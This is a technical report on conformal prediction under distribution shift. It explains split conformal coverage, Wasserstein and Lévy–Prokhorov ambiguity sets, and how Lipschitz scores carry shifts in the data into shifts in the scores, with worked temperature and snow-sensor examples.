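# Conformal prediction under distribution shift with Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov neighborhoods

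## What does conformal prediction guarantee, and how does a shift break it?

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of candidate answers that is guaranteed to contain the true answer with a probability chosen in advance, such as 90%. The set may be a range of temperatures for a weather model or a short list of labels for an image classifier. The method assumes nothing about how the model works and very little about the data. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards.

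Conformal prediction assumes little, but it does assume that new data resemble the data used to calibrate the method. Often they don't, because sensors age, customers change, or a hospital buys a new scanner. Under such a distribution shift, the guarantee no longer holds. One remedy is to set a limit in advance on how far the data may shift, then make the prediction sets large enough to keep the guarantee under every shift within that limit. This requires a way to measure the size of a shift. This report uses measures from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving probability mass from one place to another as efficiently as possible.

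### The split method

In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) credit split conformal prediction, the simplest version, to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. The method requires a trained model f and calibration data, which are n labelled examples not used to train f. The user also chooses a score s(x, y), a number that is larger when a candidate label y is a worse fit for an input x according to the model. For a model that predicts a number, a common score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|. For a classifier, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) starts with one minus the probability that the model assigns to the label.

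Scoring every calibration example with its true label gives n calibration scores. The user sorts them and takes the one at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where α is the error rate that the user will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. That score is the threshold. For a new input x, the prediction set consists of every label y whose score s(x, y) is at or below the threshold. Coverage is the probability that this set contains the true label, and the target is 1 − α.

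Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's noon temperature, with n = 999 past days for calibration and α = 0.1. Each day's score is the absolute error of its forecast. Since (n + 1)(1 − α) = 900, the threshold is the 900th smallest score. If the 999 scores are 0.001, 0.002, and so on up to 0.999 degrees, the threshold is 0.900 degrees, and each prediction set is the forecast plus or minus 0.9 degrees.

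The formula uses n + 1 because the test example has to be counted along with the n calibration examples. With n = 100, the 90% point of the calibration scores is the 90th smallest, which would give coverage of only 90/101, about 89.1%. The formula gives rank 91 and coverage of 91/101, about 90.1%. With n = 8, the formula gives rank 9, but there are only eight scores, so the threshold is infinite. The prediction set then contains every label, which is valid but useless.

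### The rank argument

The guarantee depends on the examples being exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of the sequence has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. Since the model was trained on other data, the score function can be treated as fixed, so exchangeable examples have exchangeable scores.

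To prove the guarantee, we rank all 1,000 scores, the 999 from calibration and the one of the test example with its true label, from smallest to largest. Under exchangeability, the test score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so it is among the first 900 with probability 900/1,000. In that case, at most 899 calibration scores come before it, so it is no larger than the 900th smallest calibration score, and the true label is in the set. If some scores are equal, a random draw can settle their order; *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025), a paper on forecasting financial risk, presents the argument this way and notes that ties can only raise coverage. Without ties, coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which exceeds the target by at most 1/(n + 1).

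This argument holds for a model of any quality, though the quality affects the size of the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are pure noise, the method returns a random selection of labels, just large enough to contain the right one with the required probability.

The 90% is also an average over draws of both the calibration data and the test example, called marginal coverage. Forecast sets that cover 80% of winter days and 100% of summer days meet the target if the seasons are equally common. A particular calibration set may also give coverage above or below 90%. For independent draws without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that coverage given the calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). With n = 999 calibration scores and α = 0.1, these are 900 and 100, so the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is just under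 0.01. Most calibration sets of this size therefore give coverage between 88% and 92%.

### From data to scores

P is the distribution that generates the calibration data, and Q is the one that generates the test data. Both are distributions over pairs of input and label, and an input may be an image with a million pixels. The threshold, however, is applied only to scores. Three definitions connect the distributions over pairs to the scores.

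The *pushforward* of P through the score function, written s#P, is the distribution of the score when the example comes from P. For example, if the forecast error is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the score is its absolute value, then under s#P the score is 0 with probability one third and 1 with probability two thirds.

The *cumulative distribution function* (CDF) of a distribution on the real line gives the probability of a result at or below v, for each value v. For the list 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, with equal weight on each entry, the CDF at 2 is 0.6.

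The *quantile* at level τ is the smallest value v at which the CDF is at least τ. In the same list, the quantile at level 0.5 is 2. The conformal threshold is the quantile of the calibration scores at level k/n.

For a fixed threshold, coverage is the CDF of the test score distribution s#Q, evaluated at that threshold. A shift does harm exactly when it lowers this value.

### Two ways to lose coverage

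In the temperature example, the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.900. Suppose the thermometer drifts after calibration and every absolute error grows by 0.05 degrees. A test example is now covered only if its score would have been at most 0.85 before the drift. Coverage drops from 90% to 85%, although no forecast got much worse.

Or suppose the sensor fails on 3% of days, making the error 40 degrees, and the other days stay as they were. If the failures happen at random, coverage becomes 0.97 × 0.9, or 87.3%. If they happen only on days that the set would otherwise have covered, coverage is 87%. Coverage is the same whether the error on those days is 40 degrees or 4,000.

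Corrupting 3% of the points lowers coverage by at most three percentage points, whatever the scores look like, but a small rise in every score can lower it much more if many scores lie just below the threshold. If 300 of the 999 calibration scores had fallen between 0.85 and 0.90, the same drift of 0.05 would have reduced coverage to about 60%.

Conformal prediction also loses coverage under shift on real data. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, fitted a random forest on a third of each of nine public regression data sets, calibrated on another third for 95% coverage, and tested on the rest. They then reweighted the test points along the direction in which the inputs vary most, without changing the relation between input and label, and repeated this over 50 random splits. Even mild reweighting often pushed coverage below 95%, sometimes far below. That shift was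 artificial, but Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, report the same failure without a simulated shift. On records of electricity use in Australia, standard conformal intervals fell far short of their 90% coverage target over a substantial stretch of time. Randomly splitting a data set into calibration and test parts never reveals the problem, because the random split makes the two parts exchangeable.

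### Measuring a shift by the mass that moves

One way to measure how far Q lies from P is to ask what it would take to turn P into Q. A *coupling* of P and Q describes how to move the mass. It is a joint distribution of two random points, the first distributed as P and the second as Q. Suppose P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and Q puts half at 0 and half at 3. One coupling leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the mass at 1 to 3. Another draws the two points independently, which moves more mass because the points then differ three quarters of the time instead of half.

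The *total variation* distance, TV(P, Q), is the smallest fraction of mass that a coupling can move, which is one half in the example. An older definition takes the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. In the example that event is "the point is 1", and the difference is again one half. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, prefer the coupling definition because it makes total variation a special case of optimal transport.

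The older definition directly bounds the loss of coverage if the test example is independent of the calibration data. With the calibration data held fixed, the threshold is a fixed number, and the probability that the score is at or below it differs by at most TV(P, Q) between P and Q. Coverage under Q is therefore at least 1 − α − TV(P, Q). With 3% of the mass moved, that is 87%, the figure found above for failures that occur only on covered days. Barber and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that doesn't require independence. It averages, over the calibration points, the total variation distance between the whole data sequence and the same sequence with the test point and that calibration point swapped. For independent points, their lemma bounds each of these distances by 2·TV − TV², which in the example allows a loss of about 5.9 percentage points, compared with 3 from the direct argument.

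However, total variation measures how much mass moves, not how far. Suppose P is exactly the list of 999 scores, and Q is the same list with every entry raised by 0.0005. The two lists share no entries, so all the mass has moved and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The bound is then worthless, even though actual coverage at the threshold of 0.900 falls by only a tenth of a percentage point.

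*On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two CDFs, which is 1/999 in this example. The paper includes a case in which the total variation bound on the coverage loss tends to 2, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports an interval with 90% coverage in the limit. Transport distances, such as the Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov distances, are instead applied to the data and account for how far each point moves, which total variation ignores. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance stays small when every point moves a short way and a few points move a long way.

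### One threshold for many test distributions

A user who knew how Q differs from P would not need to guard against the worst-case shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that weighting each example by the ratio of its density under Q to its density under P restores coverage of at least 1 − α, as long as Q puts no mass where P has none. But the user must know or estimate that ratio, which Angelopoulos and colleagues consider feasible mainly when only the distribution of the inputs changes, or only that of the labels.

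The robust approach asks for less knowledge and pays for it with larger sets. The user fixes an *ambiguity set*, a collection of test distributions that seem possible, and demands

Q(the prediction set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α for every Q in the ambiguity set.

The ambiguity set is usually a ball, meaning all distributions within a stated distance (the radius) of P. Cauchois and colleagues measure this distance with f-divergences, which compare densities, while Aolaritei and colleagues use the Lévy–Prokhorov distance.

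For one test distribution, a threshold achieves coverage of at least 1 − α exactly when it is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the test scores. The smallest threshold that works for every distribution in the ball is therefore the largest of these quantiles, the *worst-case quantile*. Any method for a particular ball has to find it or bound it from above.

A toy ambiguity set could have three members. The first is P itself, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its 0.9 quantile is 0.900. The second raises every score by 0.05, so its quantile is 0.950. The third moves 3% of the mass from low scores to very high ones, so its quantile is 0.930. Using the largest quantile, 0.950, widens the forecast interval from plus or minus 0.9 degrees to plus or minus 0.95, and coverage is at least 90% under all three.

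All of this assumes that Q lies in the ambiguity set. Cauchois and colleagues obtain valid coverage as long as the true shift is no larger than the radius they guessed, and *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) states membership in the Lévy–Prokhorov ball as a formal assumption of its guarantee. No amount of calibration data can confirm that assumption, because the data come from P and carry no information about Q. In the toy example, if the thermometer drifts by 0.05 degrees and the sensor also fails on 3% of the days, all of them days that the wider interval would have covered, coverage at the threshold of 0.950 is 87%. The ambiguity set contains each shift alone but not the two combined.

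## Which shifts do Wasserstein and Lévy–Prokhorov balls contain?

A thermometer can drift and also occasionally fail, so a useful ambiguity set should contain both faults together. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball does this with two radii, ε and ρ. Every point may move by up to a distance ε, and a fraction ρ of the points may move anywhere. For a drift of 0.05 degrees with failures on 3% of days, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.03 are enough. A Wasserstein ball has a single radius, which limits either the average or the maximum distance that mass moves.

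Suppose a snow-depth sensor reads 0, 10, 20, …, 90 cm under P, each with probability one tenth. After calibration, drift adds 1 cm to the nine lower readings and a fault turns the reading of 90 into 190. Under Q, the readings are then 1, 11, 21, …, 81 and 190 cm, each with probability one tenth. In a conformal problem, each point would be a pair of input and label instead of a single number, and d(z, z′) would be a distance between two such pairs.

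### Average and maximum movement

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of decision-making under a worst-case distribution, compares P and Q to two piles of sand and a coupling to a plan for reshaping one pile into the other. Given a cost for moving a unit of sand from z to z′, the lowest total cost of any plan measures how far apart the piles are.

The Wasserstein distance of order p, for p of at least 1, sets the price at the p-th power of the distance and takes the p-th root at the end:

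W_p(P, Q) = min over couplings of (E[d(Z, Z′)^p])^(1/p),

where Z has distribution P and Z′ has distribution Q. For points on a line, a cheapest plan matches the readings in order, smallest with smallest. In the example it moves nine tenths of the mass by 1 cm and one tenth by 100 cm, so W_1 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 cm. With p = 2 the long move weighs more, and the distance is √(0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 100²), about 31.6 cm.

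W_p never decreases as p increases. In the example, it is about 79 cm for p = 10 and approaches 100 cm as p goes to infinity. The limit is W_∞, the smallest r for which some coupling moves points by at most r with probability 1.

A W_1 ball with a radius of 1 cm contains the distribution in which every reading rises by 1 cm. It also contains distributions in which 1% of the readings move by a metre, or 0.01% of them by 100 metres. Readings can move any distance, but only a small fraction can move far. By Markov's inequality, a coupling with average movement r moves at most a fraction r/t of the mass farther than t. In a W_p ball of radius r, the fraction is at most (r/t)^p, so with p = 2 and a radius of 1 cm, at most 0.01% of the mass can move farther than a metre.

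W_∞ does not depend on how much mass makes the longest move. If only one reading in a million jumped by 100 cm, W_∞ would still be 100 cm. A W_∞ ball large enough to contain Q therefore also contains distributions in which every reading is off by 100 cm. A total variation ball large enough to contain Q also contains every other distribution, because P and Q share no readings and so TV(P, Q) = 1.

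### Counting only the long moves

The Lévy–Prokhorov approach makes short moves free. A move of length ε or less costs nothing, and any longer move costs 1 per unit of mass, however long it is. The cheapest plan then costs

LP_ε(P, Q) = min over couplings of Prob(d(Z, Z′) > ε),

and the Lévy–Prokhorov ball around P consists of all Q for which LP_ε(P, Q) is at most ρ.

With ε = 1 cm, matching the snow readings in order moves one tenth of the mass more than 1 cm. No transport plan can move less mass that far, because the reading of 190 cm is 100 cm from the nearest reading under P. So LP_ε is 0.1, and the ball with ε = 1 cm and ρ = 0.1 contains Q. That ball excludes the distributions in which every reading is off by a metre.

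| Distance | What its radius limits | What it leaves free | Snow example |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_1 | average distance moved | how far a small fraction moves | 10.9 cm |
| W_∞ | greatest distance moved | how much mass moves | 100 cm |
| TV | fraction of mass that moves | how far it moves | 1 |
| LP_ε with ε = 1 cm | fraction that moves farther than ε | all moves up to ε, and the length of the others | 0.1 |

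In the example, LP_ε is 1 for ε below 1 cm, 0.1 from 1 cm up to just below 100 cm, and 0 from 100 cm on. Plotted against ε, LP_ε always starts at the total variation distance, because at ε = 0 every move is longer than ε, and it reaches zero at ε = W_∞. Every pair (ε, ρ) on or above this curve gives a ball that contains Q. To allow for this shift, a user can therefore choose ε = 1 cm with ρ = 0.1 or ε = 100 cm with ρ = 0, but the two balls differ widely in which other distributions they contain.

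The area under the curve is 1 × 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 cm, which equals W_1 because a single coupling is optimal for every ε. In general the area is at most W_1, and it can be much smaller. Suppose P gives equal probability to the readings 0 to 9 cm, and Q to the readings 1 to 10 cm. One plan raises every reading by 1 cm, and another moves only the reading of 0 cm, to 10 cm. Both move the mass by 1 cm on average, so W_1 = 1 cm. But the first plan is better at ε = 1 cm, where it gives LP_ε = 0, and the second is better for ε below 1 cm, where it gives LP_ε = 0.1. The area is therefore only 0.1 cm. We can't tell from P and Q alone whether every reading drifted by 1 cm or one in ten was off by 10 cm, and the ball contains Q if either explanation fits within its radii.

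### The classical metric and Strassen's theorem

The two-radius ball descends from a metric with one radius, which Yuri Prokhorov introduced in 1956 as a generalization of an earlier metric by Paul Lévy. Its definition compares the probabilities of sets and does not mention couplings. For a set A, let A^r be the set of all points within distance r of A. The classical Lévy–Prokhorov distance is the smallest r such that

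P(A) ≤ Q(A^r) + r for every set A.

If a coupling of P and Q moves at most a fraction ρ of the mass farther than ε, then all but at most ρ of the mass that P puts in A ends up in A^ε, so P(A) ≤ Q(A^ε) + ρ for every set A. Volker Strassen proved the converse in 1965. If this inequality holds for every set, then a single coupling exists that moves at most a fraction ρ of the mass farther than ε. *A definition of qualitative robustness for general point estimators, and examples* (2014) gives the theorem in this form, with separate numbers for distance and probability, for any complete separable metric space, such as Euclidean space.

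The converse is less obvious because each set might need a different coupling. For finitely many points, it follows from a version of Hall's marriage theorem that allows some points to stay unpaired. Suppose P and Q each consist of n equally likely points, and call two points compatible if they lie within ε of each other. If every group of k points of P has at least k − ρn compatible partners in Q, then all but ρn of the points of P can be paired with distinct compatible points of Q.

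For general distributions, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* derives the result from the economics of the sand pile. Imagine a contractor who buys sand at one pile and sells it at the other, at prices that depend on the location. To win the job, the contractor can't mark up the sand by more than the owner would pay to move it: nothing for a move of up to ε, and 1 for a longer one. The contractor's best possible profit equals the cost of the owner's cheapest plan, a fact known as Kantorovich duality. Prices between 0 and 1 suffice, and any such price list is an average of lists that contain only zeros and ones. A list of zeros and ones simply marks a set, so the best profit comes from a set:

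LP_ε(P, Q) = largest value of P(A) − Q(A^ε) over all sets A.

This makes LP_ε easy to check, because any coupling gives an upper bound and any set gives a lower bound. In the snow example with ε = 1 cm, let A be the set of ten readings possible under P. The reading of 190 lies outside A^ε, so Q(A^ε) is 0.9. Since P(A) is 1, LP_ε is at least 0.1. The coupling above gives an upper bound of 0.1, so LP_ε is exactly 0.1. The theorem also implies that the classical distance is symmetric in P and Q, which isn't obvious from the definition by sets.

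In terms of couplings, the classical Lévy–Prokhorov distance is the smallest r for which LP_r(P, Q) ≤ r. Because r is both a length and a probability, changing the unit of length does more than rescale the distance. In centimetres, the distance between the two snow distributions is 1, the largest value it can take. In metres, the drift is 0.01, the jump is 1, and the distance is 0.1. The same change of unit would divide a Wasserstein distance by 100.

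Using one number for both distance and probability works for probabilists, who use the metric mainly to study convergence, which in this metric is the same as weak convergence of distributions. It is inconvenient for setting tolerances, because a sensor's precision and its failure rate are separate quantities. Lévy–Prokhorov ambiguity sets nevertheless began with the classical version, which Erdoğan and Iyengar used in 2006 for optimization problems whose constraints must hold with high probability.

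### Two separate radii

Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, separate the two roles. They study decisions based on corrupted data and distinguish noise, which comes from measuring with finite precision, from misspecification, in which a small fraction of the data is wholly wrong. Their version is more general than LP_ε because the user can specify any set of permitted displacements, and it counts the mass whose displacement falls outside that set. The set can be asymmetric, for example when a gauge can read too high but never too low.

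They start from the corrupted distribution and ask which clean distributions could have produced it. If the noise stays in the permitted set and the probability of misspecification is below ρ, the possible clean distributions are exactly those for which their version of the distance is below ρ. Noise and misspecification can therefore explain every distribution in the set.

Aolaritei and colleagues permit all displacements of length up to ε, and they apply them in the other direction, from the calibration distribution P to a possible future test distribution Q. The direction makes no difference here, because reversing a displacement doesn't change its length. The two directions would give different balls if the permitted set contained some displacements but not their reverses.

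The mathematics of the two-radius version predates both papers. *Asymptotics for Strassen's Optimal Transport Problem* (2019) credits Strassen with the problem of choosing a coupling that minimizes the probability of a cost above a given threshold. Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier, led to a cost of the same kind. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022), this cost determines the lowest error any classifier can achieve against such an attacker when there are two equally common classes.

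A drawback of the separation is that LP_ε at a fixed ε violates the triangle inequality. Suppose three distributions have all their mass at 0, ε and 2ε respectively. Two point masses have only one coupling, which moves all the mass from one point to the other. The moves from 0 to ε and from ε to 2ε are no longer than ε, so LP_ε is 0 for both pairs. The move from 0 to 2ε is longer than ε, so LP_ε is 1 for that pair, whereas the triangle inequality would allow at most 0.

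Aolaritei and colleagues call LP_ε a pseudo-metric, but it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. A pseudo-metric, as the word is usually used, can assign distance zero to different distributions but must still satisfy that inequality. Bennouna and Van Parys use the term "pseudo divergence metric". Wang, one of the collaborators on the conformal method, uses "pseudo-divergence" in the 2025 thesis *Robust Inference via Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*. That term is safer because it doesn't imply the triangle inequality.

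The robust guarantee doesn't need the triangle inequality, because it only asks whether Q is in the ball. The failure does matter for shifts that follow one another. A weaker inequality takes over, in which the tolerances add up as well:

LP_{ε₁+ε₂}(P, R) ≤ LP_{ε₁}(P, Q) + LP_{ε₂}(Q, R).

The proof uses a standard result called the gluing lemma to combine a coupling of P and Q with a coupling of Q and R into a joint distribution of three points. If the distance from the first point to the third is more than ε₁ + ε₂, then the distance from the first to the second is more than ε₁ or the distance from the second to the third is more than ε₂. The probability of that is at most the sum on the right. So if the data shift within radii ε and ρ in each of two successive years, a ball around the original calibration distribution needs radii of 2ε and 2ρ to be sure of containing the final distribution.

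### Small moves for all, then large moves for a few

The intuitive description of the ball, in which every point moves a little and a few points move anywhere, is also an exact one. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that Q is in the ball with radii ε and ρ exactly when some intermediate distribution P̃ satisfies

W_∞(P, P̃) ≤ ε and TV(P̃, Q) ≤ ρ.

In the snow example, P̃ has the readings 1, 11, 21, …, 81 and 90. It includes the drift but not the fault. The W_∞ distance from P to P̃ is 1 cm, and the total variation distance from P̃ to Q is 0.1.

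For any Q in the ball, we can construct P̃ from the coupling that attains LP_ε(P, Q) by carrying out its moves of length up to ε and leaving the rest of the mass in place. No mass moves farther than ε, so P̃ satisfies the condition on W_∞. P̃ can differ from Q only through the mass that the coupling moves farther than ε, which is at most a fraction ρ of the total.

In the other direction, suppose that a suitable P̃ exists. The inequality for successive shifts, with tolerances ε and 0, gives

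LP_ε(P, Q) ≤ LP_ε(P, P̃) + LP_0(P̃, Q) ≤ 0 + ρ,

because LP_0 is the total variation distance. Hence Q is in the ball. Since LP_ε treats P and Q alike, the two steps can also swap places: replacing a fraction ρ of the mass first and then moving every point by up to ε leads to the same set of distributions.

The Lévy–Prokhorov ball reduces to a familiar ball when either radius is zero. If ε = 0, the intermediate distribution must be P, so the ball is the total variation ball of radius ρ, which describes an attacker who may alter a few inputs completely. If ρ = 0, the intermediate distribution must be Q, so the ball is the W_∞ ball of radius ε, which describes an attacker who may alter every input slightly. (The corollary in the paper prints this radius as ρ, evidently a typo.)

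### Noise and replacement

The same ball has a description in terms of single data points. A distribution Q belongs to it exactly when one can generate a test point from a calibration point Z by the rule

Z′ = Z + N if B = 0, and Z′ = C if B = 1.

Here N is a perturbation of length at most ε, B equals 1 with probability at most ρ and 0 otherwise, and C is a replacement that can have any distribution. To obtain these variables from a coupling, we draw a pair (Z, Z′). If Z and Z′ are within ε of each other, we set B = 0 and N = Z′ − Z. Otherwise, we set B = 1 and C = Z′.

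N, B and C may depend on Z and on one another. For example, the thermometer may read too high on hot days and too low on cold ones, and the sensor may fail on exactly the days the prediction set would otherwise have covered.

This freedom also distinguishes the ball from Peter Huber's contamination model from robust statistics, in which a fraction ρ of the sample comes from an arbitrary distribution and the rest comes from P. With ρ = 0.1, the snow reading of 90 keeps a probability of at least 0.09 under contamination, because nine tenths of the data still follow P. In the Lévy–Prokhorov ball with the same ρ, the probability of that reading can fall to zero.

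The rule has to reproduce the distribution of the test data, but it doesn't have to describe how those data arose. If a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and tests on this year's, nobody has perturbed or replaced a patient. The requirement is that the two groups can be paired so that at most a fraction ρ of the pairs are farther apart than ε. Both replaced points and slightly moved points may land where P has no mass, which many f-divergence balls don't allow.

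Some ordinary shifts still need large radii. Suppose a clinic's patients are 30% children and 70% adults at calibration, and the shares later become equal. If the records of children and adults are more than ε apart, LP_ε is at least 0.2, even if neither group has changed. In the worst case, a shift of that size could put at least 20% of scores above any finite threshold, twice the error rate that 90% coverage allows, so no finite threshold can guarantee that coverage. Aolaritei and colleagues give demographic changes as an example of a global shift, but with ordinary coverage targets the ball can contain only small ones.

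The meaning of ε depends on the distance d, which for labelled data has to weigh changes in the input against changes in the label. A change that a person would barely notice can be large under d. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels alters most of its pixel values but not what it shows. If d is based on pixel differences, the shift may exceed ε and count toward ρ as a replacement.

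## How does a shift in the data become a shift in the scores?

A Lévy–Prokhorov ball limits how the data may move, but the conformal threshold applies only to scores. To connect the two, we need to know how much a score can change when a data point moves a short way. A score function is *k-Lipschitz* if it never changes by more than k times the distance moved:

|s(z) − s(z′)| ≤ k · d(z, z′) for all pairs z = (x, y) and z′ = (x′, y′).

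Here k is a slope, not the rank k used in the split method. In the temperature example, the score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|. If the thermometer drifts by 0.05 degrees and the inputs stay the same, the score changes by at most 0.05, so k = 1 is enough for shifts in the label alone.

### From a ball of data to a ball of scores

Aolaritei and colleagues prove that if the score s is k-Lipschitz and Q lies in the ball of radii ε and ρ around P, then the score distribution s#Q lies in the ball of radii kε and ρ around s#P.

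To prove this, we take the coupling of P and Q that attains LP_ε(P, Q) and draw a pair (Z, Z′) from it. The two scores s(Z) and s(Z′) then form a coupling of s#P and s#Q. If these scores differ by more than kε, the points Z and Z′ must be more than ε apart, because the Lipschitz condition keeps the scores of closer points within kε. Therefore

LP_{kε}(s#P, s#Q) ≤ Prob(|s(Z) − s(Z′)| > kε) ≤ Prob(d(Z, Z′) > ε) ≤ ρ.

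The local radius is multiplied by k because it is a distance, and the score function increases distances by at most a factor of k. The global radius does not change because it is a fraction of points. A similar argument works for W_p. Under the coupling that attains W_p(P, Q), each pair of scores differs by at most k times the distance between the points, so W_p between the score distributions is at most k · W_p(P, Q).

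Working with scores instead of the data removes most of the difficulty. A 224 × 224 colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers, and a direct search for the worst test distribution would range over all distributions of such photographs. A thousand calibration photographs give only a poor estimate of P, but their scores give a good estimate of s#P. The scores lie on a line, and only higher scores reduce coverage, so the harmful direction is obvious. The original space matters only through the number k.

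After proving the result, Aolaritei and colleagues drop k from the notation and measure ε in units of score. Readers of their later formulas have to divide ε by k to find how far the data can move. If k = 10, a radius of 0.1 on the scores allows the data to move by only 0.01.

### Why the score ball can be too large

Every allowed shift in the data produces a score distribution inside the score ball, but the ball can contain distributions that no allowed shift produces.

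Suppose the data are numbers, P puts all its mass at z = 0, and the score is max(0, z − 10), which is 1-Lipschitz. With ε = 1 and ρ = 0, the data can move no further than z = 1, where the score is still 0. But the score ball also contains the distribution with all its mass at a score of 1, because the ball's radius depends on the score's slope beyond z = 10, which the data cannot reach.

Ignoring the range of the score also adds slack. A score defined as one minus a probability can't exceed 1, but a ball of distributions on the whole real line includes some with scores of 1.2 or 40. The ball around a distribution of absolute errors likewise includes some with negative scores, but these are harmless because they only raise coverage.

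This slack makes prediction sets larger than necessary but does not invalidate them, because a threshold that guarantees coverage for every distribution in the larger collection also does so for those in the smaller one. The local part has no slack in some problems. For example, if only the label can shift, moving it away from the forecast by ε raises the absolute error by exactly ε every day.

When ρ = 0, we can also write down the worst-case quantile exactly. Let s^ε(z) be the highest score at any point within ε of z. The worst distribution in the W_∞ ball moves each point to the highest-scoring point within ε of it, so the worst-case quantile is the quantile of s^ε(Z) under P. The Lipschitz bound replaces s^ε(z) with s(z) + kε, which is at least as large and much easier to compute.

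### Distances that include labels

The proof needs only one consequence of the Lipschitz condition, namely that points within ε of each other have scores within kε. Whether this holds depends on the choice of distance d between input-label pairs.

If the score is the absolute error and the forecast f is L-Lipschitz in its input, the score changes by at most the change in the label plus L times the change in the input. The constant k is then the larger of L and 1 if d adds the two changes, or √(L² + 1) if d is the Euclidean length of the combined change. For L = 3, k is 3 in the first case and about 3.16 in the second.

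Categorical labels are harder to handle. Aolaritei and colleagues treat the label as a real number and apply one norm to the input and label together. If "cat" is coded as 3, "dog" as 5 and "truck" as 9, a cat is closer to a dog than to a truck only because of the numbering. The constant k would also have to be large, because changing the label alone can change the score a lot. For example, a classifier that gives a photograph a probability of 0.95 for "dog" and 0.01 for "cat" assigns these labels scores of 0.05 and 0.99.

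A simple remedy is to set the distance between any two differently labelled points above ε. Local moves then never change the label, every relabelled example counts toward ρ, and the score only has to be Lipschitz in the input for each fixed label. Research on perturbed inputs makes the same restriction. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) notes that most scores are not Lipschitz in the label, so its method gives no straightforward certificate against an attacker who flips calibration labels.

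### Steep scores

A common score for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to the label. This score rises by 0.02 when p falls from 0.52 to 0.51, but by 0.69 when p falls from 0.02 to 0.01. The slope has magnitude 1/p, which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so the score is not Lipschitz as a function of p. If a random forest gives a label no votes, the score is infinite.

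But a score can grow without bound and still be Lipschitz in the input. Most neural classifiers compute their probabilities from *logits*, one unrestricted number per class, by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. The negative log-probability changes by at most √2 times the Euclidean distance between two logit vectors. So if the map from input to logits is L-Lipschitz, this score is k-Lipschitz in the input with k = √2·L.

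Conversely, a bounded and continuous score can be too steep to meet the Lipschitz condition. For example, the square root on the interval from 0 to 1 rises by 0.01 between 0 and 0.0001, a hundred times the distance, and closer to zero the ratio grows without limit. This contradicts the statement by Aolaritei and colleagues that every continuous score on a compact set (a closed and bounded one, in Euclidean space) meets the condition. A score with a continuous derivative on a compact convex set does meet it.

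A neural network usually has such a constant, but Massena and colleagues cite a proof that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm exists unless P = NP. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the product exceeds a million.

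Even the exact constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which may occur far from the data or in a direction that no shift takes. Massena and colleagues use the score 1 − sigmoid((t − b)/T), where t is the logit of the label, b and T are fixed, and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The steepest slope of this score is 1/(4T). For T = 0.1 that is 2.5, but the slope is only about 0.07 when t is half a unit from b. A bound that uses the local slope can therefore be far smaller than one that uses the global constant.

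### The same noise in two norms

The radius ε has no meaning until the user chooses a norm. The maximum norm, or ℓ∞, is the largest absolute change in any coordinate. The Euclidean norm, or ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If noise changes each of d coordinates by at most u, its maximum norm is at most u, but its Euclidean norm can be as large as u√d.

If noise changes each of an image's d values by at most u, its Euclidean length can reach u√d, which is about 388u for an image with 3 × 224 × 224 values. If the noise in each value is independent and uniform between −u and u, the typical length is still u√(d/3), or 224u for the same image.

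Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 in 255 equal steps, as in an ordinary image file. Changing every value by one step, which few people would notice, moves the image by a Euclidean distance of about 1.52. A Euclidean radius of 0.02 would cover a one-step change in only 26 of the 150,528 values.

Converting a tolerance from one norm to the other can therefore make the bound much looser than necessary. Suppose a score equals the value of a single pixel channel, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 in either norm. Noise of at most u per coordinate changes this score by at most u, but a Euclidean ball large enough to contain that noise gives a bound of 388u. If the score is instead the average of all the values, its Euclidean constant is 1/388, and the bound is exactly u. The conversion greatly loosens the bound when the score depends on only a few coordinates, but not when it depends on all of them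 equally.

### Perturbed inputs and the W_∞ ball

The main techniques for bounding score changes come from work on adversarial examples, where the goal is a prediction set that still contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α after an attacker moves the input by up to ε. The attacker can choose a different perturbation for each input but can't change the label.

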